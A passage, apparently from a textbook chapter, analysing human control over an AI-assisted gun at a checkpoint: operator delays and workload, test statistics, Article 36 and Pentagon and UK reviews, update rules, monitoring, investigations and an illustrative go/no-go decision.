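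This works only if the two signs are independent. Heavily loaded cars are labelled more often and also take longer to stop. If 1 in 100 labelled innocent drivers hits the barrier, there would be 100 such cars alongside the 89 with bombs, and the chance that a labelled car that hits the barrier has a bomb falls to 47%. The family driving home from the market was in this position. A second camera running the same classifier would be even less independent, because it would repeat the first one's mistakes.

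The operator's judgement can count as independent evidence if they form it before seeing the machine's recommendation. Holbrook and colleagues suggest having people deliberate first, or showing the recommendation only on request. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a medical review, similarly recommends first making an independent assessment, then deliberately looking for contradictions.

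Whenever the barrier at the gate closes, the screen could show the car and the pavement for 2 seconds before revealing whether the car also passed the strict threshold for a possible target. This delay would take a fifth of the operator's 10 seconds, so it is acceptable at 50 km/h but probably not at 80.

### Adding delay

The Tornado might have survived if the Patriot crew had waited. A compulsory pause before firing allows time for the evidence to change, and even a few seconds may let a frightened operator notice something. At the gate, the car comes 14 metres closer each second, so it would travel 42 metres during a 3-second pause, which is another reason to slow traffic with the concrete blocks.

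Delay is much less risky when an army is working through a list of named targets than it is in missile defence. A target may move house, or a chance to attack may pass, but reviewers can usually spend ten minutes on the file beforehand and then need only a short final check of who is in the building. An army that treats the list as urgently as missile defence loses this review time unnecessarily.

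### Limiting the workload

A unit that knows how long a proper check takes can work out how many decisions it can make in a day. Twenty reviewers who each work 8 hours a day and spend 10 minutes on each name can check 960 names a day. If a proper check takes 4 hours, they can check 40. Any names the software produces beyond that limit have to wait. Without such a limit, reviewers can keep up with a faster system only by checking each name less thoroughly.

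This has a military drawback, because some of the people waiting on the list may be planning attacks. Commanders will sensibly want to put the most dangerous people first. Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany have considered going further by allowing strikes that rely on such systems only against high-value targets, or by presuming a strike unlawful if expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed number. Shereshevsky acknowledges that high-value targets would be hard to define. Stricter limits could also encourage fighters to hide among civilians.

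At the gate, each operator could be limited to judging one labelled car at a time. If a second car gets a label while the first operator is still judging, the other operator takes it. If a third gets a label while both are busy, the barrier has to stop it. Attackers may discover this limit and send decoys. Without it, though, an operator would have 3 seconds per car, which wouldn't stop attackers reliably and would endanger every other driver.

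### Making refusal easy

The gate's refusal button takes a single press, and operators shouldn't have to give a reason at the time. The system also shouldn't object to a refusal. In the first of Holbrook and colleagues' experiments, the robot objected when people stuck to their answers despite its disagreement, and those people became about 9 points less confident on a 100-point scale. In the second experiment, the loss was 11 points with the talkative humanoid and 7 with the machine that only displayed text. A message such as "Are you sure? Threat level high" after each refusal would probably reduce operators' confidence in the same way.

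But a system that never warns its operators can't help them correct a mistake. If the *Vincennes*'s systems had warned the crew insistently that the aircraft was climbing, 290 people might have lived. The designers can resolve this by having the system warn only against firing. It may interrupt an operator who is about to fire to point out a pedestrian or a car that has begun to brake, but it gives no warning when the operator decides not to fire.

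That choice makes it more likely that an operator will wrongly let a bomb through, and the guards near the gate bear the risk. They are entitled to know this and to have a barrier strong enough and far enough away to protect them when the operator says no.

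## Testing, approving and watching the team in use

Guards who depend on the barrier and its operators need to know that the two work together, which separate tests can't show. Suppose engineers find that the gun fires 1 second after an operator selects a car, and trainers find that operators take 1.5 seconds to notice a pedestrian and press cancel. If someone steps out just as the operator selects the car, and the software doesn't detect them, the gun fires half a second before the operator can stop it, even though each figure looked fine in its own report.

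Van Diggelen and colleagues describe meaningful human control as a relation between people, technology and context, so no one can assess it by examining the technology alone. They support the engineers' motto "fail fast, fail often", but where lives are at risk they want the failures to happen in a laboratory. They propose three measures for these laboratory experiments.

### Three measures of human control

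**Experienced control** is how much control people feel they have. Researchers measure it with questionnaires and interviews, which are cheap and useful for finding out what irritates operators. But the feeling may be wrong. Testers could check by secretly disconnecting the cancel button in some simulated attacks. If operators report just as much control in those runs, their answers are a poor measure of the control they actually have. An operator may also make the opposite mistake and feel powerless at a gate that the commander controls well through rules set in advance.

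People have **moral ability** when they have enough skill, time and awareness of the situation to decide well. To test an operator's awareness, trainers can freeze a simulation, blank the screen and ask who was standing on the pavement. A commander who sets rules in advance needs to be tested on how well they predict the circumstances. On Monday, the commander could write down how many times that week someone will be within 20 metres of a car when the barrier closes. If they predict five times and it happens forty times, they don't know the street well enough to write rules for it.

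This measure does not distinguish between being able to judge and actually judging. An operator with plenty of time and a clear view may still fire because they fear an inquiry. The measure also covers only the situations that testers thought to stage.

**Values evaluation** tests whether the team's conduct fits its members' moral values. Nobody can observe those values directly, so Van Diggelen and colleagues suggest asking members afterwards whether they found the team's decisions ethically appropriate. Members will probably judge a shot more kindly if they know the car contained a bomb, so they should watch a replay that stops before the outcome. More seriously, the team's values may be bad. Guards who have come to hate the city's residents could approve of everything the team did. Someone from outside the base, such as the paramedic who helped with the ambulance scenario, should therefore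 judge the same replays.

Operators who feel fully in control but can't say who was on the pavement are the most worrying, because they won't ask for help. If operators have the time and information they need but later regret what they did, more training probably won't solve the problem, and the commander should look at the orders.

### How many trials are enough

A test without failures is weaker evidence than it sounds. Suppose the gun has an unknown probability *p* of failing in each trial, and testers run *n* independent trials without a failure. Statisticians work out an upper limit for *p* as follows:

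1. The chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.
2. Find the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. With any higher failure rate, such a clean run would be even less likely.
3. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of (1 − *p*) is about −*p*. So *np* ≈ 3, and the limit is *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

To show with 95% confidence that the gun fails less than once in 1,000 trials, testers therefore need about 3,000 clean trials. This doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the gun is good enough. It means that a gun with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would pass the test only 5% of the time. If failures do occur, the testers need a longer test:

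| Failures in the test | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | About 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | About 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | About 6,300 |
| 3 | 7.8/*n* | About 7,800 |

Two of the gate's earlier requirements look weak by this standard. One requires test drivers to approach 50 times while a reviewer checks that the operator has 8 seconds. Even if all 50 runs succeed, the operator could have too little time in almost 6% of approaches. Similarly, after 20 successful refusals, the refusal button could still fail about 14% of the time.

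The test can also reject a good gun. One that fails only once in 10,000 trials has about a 26% chance of at least one failure in 3,000. A contractor whose gun is rejected will want to try again, but repeated attempts also give a worse gun more chances to pass. A gun that fails once in 1,000 trials has a 23% chance of passing at least one of five attempts. The test plan should state in advance what happens after a failure, and the reviewers should see every attempt.

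The trials also have to be independent, which is hard to achieve with human operators. Thirty operators who each handle 100 approaches give 3,000 results, but one slow operator may account for many of the failures. If results from the same operator have a correlation of only 0.05, a standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + 99 × 0.05, or 5.95. The 3,000 trials then count as only about 500 independent trials, and the limit rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 170.

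The limit applies only to conditions like those in the test. If 300 of the 3,000 trials took place in fog, the testers have shown only that the failure rate in fog is below 1 in 100. And attackers don't choose cars at random. If they discover that the classifier never labels cars with a roof rack, they can use only those cars and it will miss every bomb, however rare roof racks were in the test. The ministry should also pay a separate team to look for ways to fool the system, and judge that team by how many it finds.

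For some failures, testing can't provide enough evidence. A thousand cars pass each day, so if the gun fired at an unselected car once in 1,000 times, it would do so about once a day. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take 3 million trials without a failure, or about eight years of traffic. A physical safeguard, such as a firing circuit that has power only while an operator holds down a switch, is more convincing because engineers can inspect the switch and work out how it might fail, which they can't do with the classifier.

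### The weapons review

Someone must have the power to act on test results. Under Article 36, a state must determine whether the use of a new weapon would break international law "in some or all circumstances". Reviewers usually ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes needless suffering, and whether soldiers can aim it at a specific military target.

The hard part of the lawyers' review is judging whether the gun, the classifier and two operators together can distinguish a car bomb from a bread van, since a rapid-fire gun alone would pass easily. To judge this, the lawyers need the test results, including those for heavily loaded cars. They don't have to foresee every misuse, but they can approve the gun on conditions, for example that it is used only with a working barrier.

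The review also has institutional weaknesses. Each state designs its own procedure, no international body checks the result, and the protocol doesn't require publication. Article 36 covers any new "means or method of warfare", but a ministry might buy the classifier as ordinary camera software and never show it to the lawyers. The United States hasn't joined the protocol, although its own policy requires legal reviews of new weapons.

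### The American senior review

The 2023 text of Directive 3000.09 also requires three senior officials to approve some autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the armed forces receive them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them for the second.

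The directive also sets requirements for weapons that don't need this review. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) lists tests of hardware and software, training that covers the system's limits in realistic conditions, and an interface that is "readily understandable to trained operators". If a semi-autonomous weapon loses its communications link, it must not select new targets on its own.

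The gun at the gate wouldn't need review by the senior officials, because the directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode. Even the automatic mode that the designers rejected might have been exempt. The directive also exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend a staffed base against sudden or mass attacks, if they target equipment, and an official could argue that a car with a driver inside is equipment.

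It is unclear how often the review has happened. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review". Either no proposed weapon had met the criteria, or those that did had received waivers. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the Senior Review for urgent military needs, but not the legal review. The Senior Review therefore couldn't have blocked any design by then, though it might have discouraged contractors from proposing some.

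The directive may soon change. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that a June 2026 White House order requires the Pentagon to update it and review it every year. A press release from the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego quotes the order's aim to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The 90-day deadline for the update passed on 3 September, but the Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 text remains the best guide.

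Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a revision shortened testing or made it harder for commanders and operators to exercise judgement. Other senators want Congress to set the rules, since a department can rewrite its own directive. The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, from Chris Coons and Jack Reed, would put review and verification requirements into law. Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep lethal force under human authority (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026).

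In November 2026 Hegseth reissued guidance meant to shorten the historically long approval process for weapons that shoot down drones, according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). The Pentagon has reason to move faster, because people die when these defences arrive late. But less testing doesn't necessarily give soldiers a useful weapon sooner. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) quotes Owen Daniels, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology: "Responsible AI should be considered the same as operationally effective AI". He argues this because good testing shows operators a system's strengths and weaknesses. Shortening the queue for a review seems much safer than shortening the tests that reviewers rely on.

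### Britain's responsible officers

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) covers much more than weapons. It applies to object-recognition software, planning tools and even language models that help with personnel work. The policy would therefore cover the classifier whether or not anyone called it a weapon.

The ministry's branches name Responsible AI Senior Officers, who must be qualified and have adequate resources. Separate "risk owners" judge whether there is enough evidence to rely on a system, and must keep doing so throughout its life. The more a unit relies on the system, the stronger the evidence must be. Weak evidence might justify using the classifier to close the barrier but not to choose targets.

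One rule would be especially useful if the contractor had adapted the classifier from a civilian product, such as a car park management system. It would require the project to identify how military use differs and test whether performance drops. One difference is that an enemy is more likely than a driver in a car park to try to fool the camera.

JSP 936 also calls for a judgement about whether to adopt AI instead of existing technology. For the more serious risks, staff should record their reasons and get them approved. At the gate, this would force someone to compare the gun with concrete blocks. But the document uses "should" for recommended good practice and "must" for duties.

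The cover note describes the requirements as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state". Teams that can't yet meet them should understand the risk and plan how to comply later. If a particular system can't meet a requirement, the project can adapt the requirement after assessing the additional risk. The ministry accepts that some concepts may be impossible to deliver ethically, but thinks it much more likely that developers can find an acceptable way.

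This flexibility is sensible for a planning tool, but it could let a gun project continue for years without its most important test being done. How much a responsible officer can do to prevent this depends on the authority the branch delegates to them. An officer who can only advise can put warnings on record but cannot stop the project.

| | Article 36 review | Senior review under Directive 3000.09 | JSP 936 |
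|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | New weapons, means and methods of warfare | Autonomous weapons without an exemption | Nearly all military AI that carries a significant risk |
| What it could stop at the gate | A gun that can't be used lawfully on this street | A gun that selects cars itself, unless an exemption applies | Reliance on a classifier without enough evidence |
| What could get through | A lawful gun that the base doesn't need | The gun in its normal setting | A gun with unmet requirements and a plan to meet them later |

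None of these reviews is designed to detect that a commander has moved a concrete block six months after approval, so the ministry also needs people who watch the system in use.

### Training and limits on use

Approval should cover a particular combination of people, equipment and place. If the ministry moves the gun to a second gate on a faster road, the operators have less time and the old test results no longer apply. The software can keep the gun locked outside the approved location, but it can't detect whether the road has become busier.

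Operators need approval too. An operator could qualify by completing unannounced drills, and lose the qualification after a month away or a major software update. Van Diggelen and colleagues expect control to improve as people learn to predict a system's responses, so replacing experienced operators with new ones weakens the team even if the equipment stays the same.

The Pentagon seems to be preparing for operators to specialise. A memo that Vincent obtained set 4 December 2026 as the deadline for directing the services on robotics career fields. A specialist can gain years of experience, but may also become less willing to say that a weapon should stay switched off.

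### Updates that reopen approval

An update can make a system better on average but worse for some of the people it affects. Suppose a new version of the classifier labels four vehicles a day instead of five, but starts to label hospital vans. It now endangers people whom the old version did not. Testers should run both versions on the same recordings and look at every vehicle that the two label differently. They also need new recordings for each update, because developers gradually learn to pass a familiar test.

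Directive 3000.09 requires fresh testing when a software change could weaken safety features, or when machine learning changes how the system operates. The ICRC likewise advises states to repeat the legal review if a modification changes a weapon's function. For the gate, it helps to decide in advance which changes count:

- A correction to the spelling on a screen needs only a quick check.
- A new classifier, camera or threshold reopens the tests for bombs and loaded cars, and the drills with operators.
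- Any change to the firing circuit or to how operators select a car reopens everything.
- A change outside the software, such as fewer operators or a missing concrete block, suspends approval until someone has recalculated the available time.

These rules take time to follow. At five minutes per run, 3,000 trials take 250 hours, or about a month of eight-hour days. A contractor who delivers an update every week can't repeat the trials each time. This problem will probably get worse, because programmers now use AI to write software faster. The Pentagon's guidance on AI-assisted software development, titled "Accelerated Mission Software", has been in force since 8 September 2026, according to *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026). Engineers can reduce the amount of retesting by keeping the firing circuit completely separate from the classifier, so that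 a new classifier can't affect it.

A classifier that kept learning in service would change between tests, so the version running at the gate would never be exactly the one the ministry approved. The base should use a fixed version and keep the previous one ready in case an update goes wrong.

### Checks while the system runs

Before unlocking the gun, the software should check that the barrier works, the pavement is visible, two qualified operators are present and the installed version is the approved one. It should repeat these checks continuously and lock the gun if any of them fails. A fault in the checks themselves should also lock it.

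Other problems show up only in the pattern of results. On the strict setting, the classifier labels about five cars a day. If labels occur independently, a day with 13 or more will happen by chance about once in 500 days, and two days in a row with none about once in 22,000. So many labels in a day might mean that attackers are sending decoys or that an update has gone wrong, and two days with none might mean that the camera is dirty. Thursdays are market days and bring more vans, so staff should compare each Thursday with other Thursdays.

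The base can also mix recordings of mock bombs into the live display, as airports do with X-ray images of fake weapons. This gives operators practice and shows whether they still notice danger. The gun must lock during the exercise, and the instructors also need to show plenty of innocent cars. If half the test cars contain bombs, operators may expect bombs in real traffic and become too ready to fire.

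### Investigating and withdrawing

After any shooting, the base should lock the gun, preserve the software unchanged and copy the records to a place where neither the operators nor the contractor can alter them. It should also investigate near misses, because an operator selecting a family car as a target and cancelling in time gives the team the same warning as a death.

Civil aviation offers a useful model. Under international rules, accident investigators look for causes to prevent another accident and leave blame to separate proceedings, which gives people less reason to hide mistakes. At the gate, one inquiry could look for changes to the system while another decides whether anyone should face consequences. The second inquiry needs enough evidence of its own to give the family an answer, even if every useful statement made to the first is confidential.

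To find out whether the problem lies with one person, investigators can show the recording to five other operators and stop it before the shot. If four of them also select the car, replacing the original operator won't prevent the next death.

Locking the gun should be easier than unlocking it. Each of the two operators, the shift leader and the safety officer should be able to lock it immediately, but only the official who approved it should be able to put it back into service. The gun will sometimes be locked unnecessarily, and the guards will have to manage with the barrier until it is back in service.

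The contractor may be the first to discover a fault, for example when another customer reports it. But according to Small Wars Journal (2026), the White House memorandum calls for contracts that prevent vendors from disabling mission-critical systems without federal approval. This protects soldiers from a company that might switch off their equipment during a battle. It also means that an engineer who learns that the classifier mislabels ambulances may have no right to switch it off. The contract should require the engineer to call someone who has that right, and should provide the phone number.

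### What a complete log leaves out

A good log would contain the video, the label, the threshold, the software version, what each operator saw and the time of every button press. It would also include refusals, because without them nobody can tell whether operators ever say no. An investigator could use such a log to reconstruct the last minute before a shot almost perfectly, but even then nobody might be held accountable for the death.

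A log provides evidence for holding people to account, but keeping one doesn't oblige anyone to explain the shot or judge the explanation. Even a complete log goes unused if the ministry classifies it or no official has the authority to demand it.

The log also has a bias. It records the operator's actions to a fraction of a second, but not the ministry official's failure to pass on page 212 of the developers' report or the commander's remark at breakfast that another missed bomb would end careers. An inquiry that relies on the log will have the most detail about the operator and may therefore blame the operator most, which makes a moral crumple zone more likely. The records should also cover decisions, including who changed the staffing, who moved the blocks and what warnings they had received.

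Oversight bodies also need enough staff to meet and review records. In October 2026 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on the Pentagon office that oversees responsible AI. Oliverio writes that in February the office had filled three of its ten posts for this work, and that 29 of the 64 efforts in its plan were still incomplete by April. Its working council did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025 because staff were busy with other tasks, such as guidance on generative AI. These gaps don't show that any particular weapon is unsafe.

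At the gate, the ministry inspector who hears the commander's explanations should ask about cancelled selections as well as shots. The inspector must not depend on the commander for promotion, and needs access to the log and the right to question officials and contractors. Residents should receive as much of the explanation as the base can safely give.

### Go or no-go

It is now week 16, when the ministry must decide whether to accept the gun. These results are invented for illustration:

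| Test | Required | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Loaded innocent cars labelled | At most 12 of 2,000 | 9 |
| Mock car bombs labelled | At least 80 of 100 | 84 |
| Shots at a car that no operator selected | None in 3,000 attempts | None |
| Unannounced drills in which the operator decides within 8 seconds | All 60 | 56 |
| Drills in which the operator can say who was on the pavement | At least 57 of 60 | 49 |
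| Drills in which the operator cancels in time when a dummy steps out | All 60 | 11 |

The equipment passed every test that didn't involve an operator, but the team failed all three that did. With 4 late decisions in 60 drills, the true rate of late decisions could be as high as 15%. The gun is therefore not approved. The classifier and the barrier can go into service without the gun, because a wrong label would then delay most drivers by a minute. This approval depends on the barrier being far enough from the guards and the bus stop, and on ambulance crews having their direct line.

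The next step is to install concrete blocks that slow every car to 5 metres per second. Operators would then have about 28 seconds, and the gun could wait 2 seconds after a selection, giving them time to cancel while the car moves only 10 metres. The ministry should repeat the drills with operators who haven't seen them before, and test the barrier by driving a heavy van at it at the new speed. If the barrier stops the van reliably, the gun would add very little protection, and the ministry should send it back.

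The no-go could change if the heavy van breaks through, no stronger barrier is available and the team passes the repeated drills. Approval should then cover only this street, this software version and clear weather, and should expire after 30 days. The gun should lock again, pending a review, if:

- it fires at an innocent person, or at a car that no operator selected;
- an operator decides too late in an unannounced drill;
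- operators start to select more than a very small share of labelled cars without independent evidence of an attack;
- attackers change their vehicles or methods;
- anyone moves a block, reduces the staff or changes the equipment without a new check.

The base also has to move the barrier or change when it closes if ambulances arrive late, or if an attacker sets off a bomb among drivers waiting at it. The ministry should agree on all these signs before it unlocks anything, because commanders will be least willing to lock the gun in the week after a bombing.
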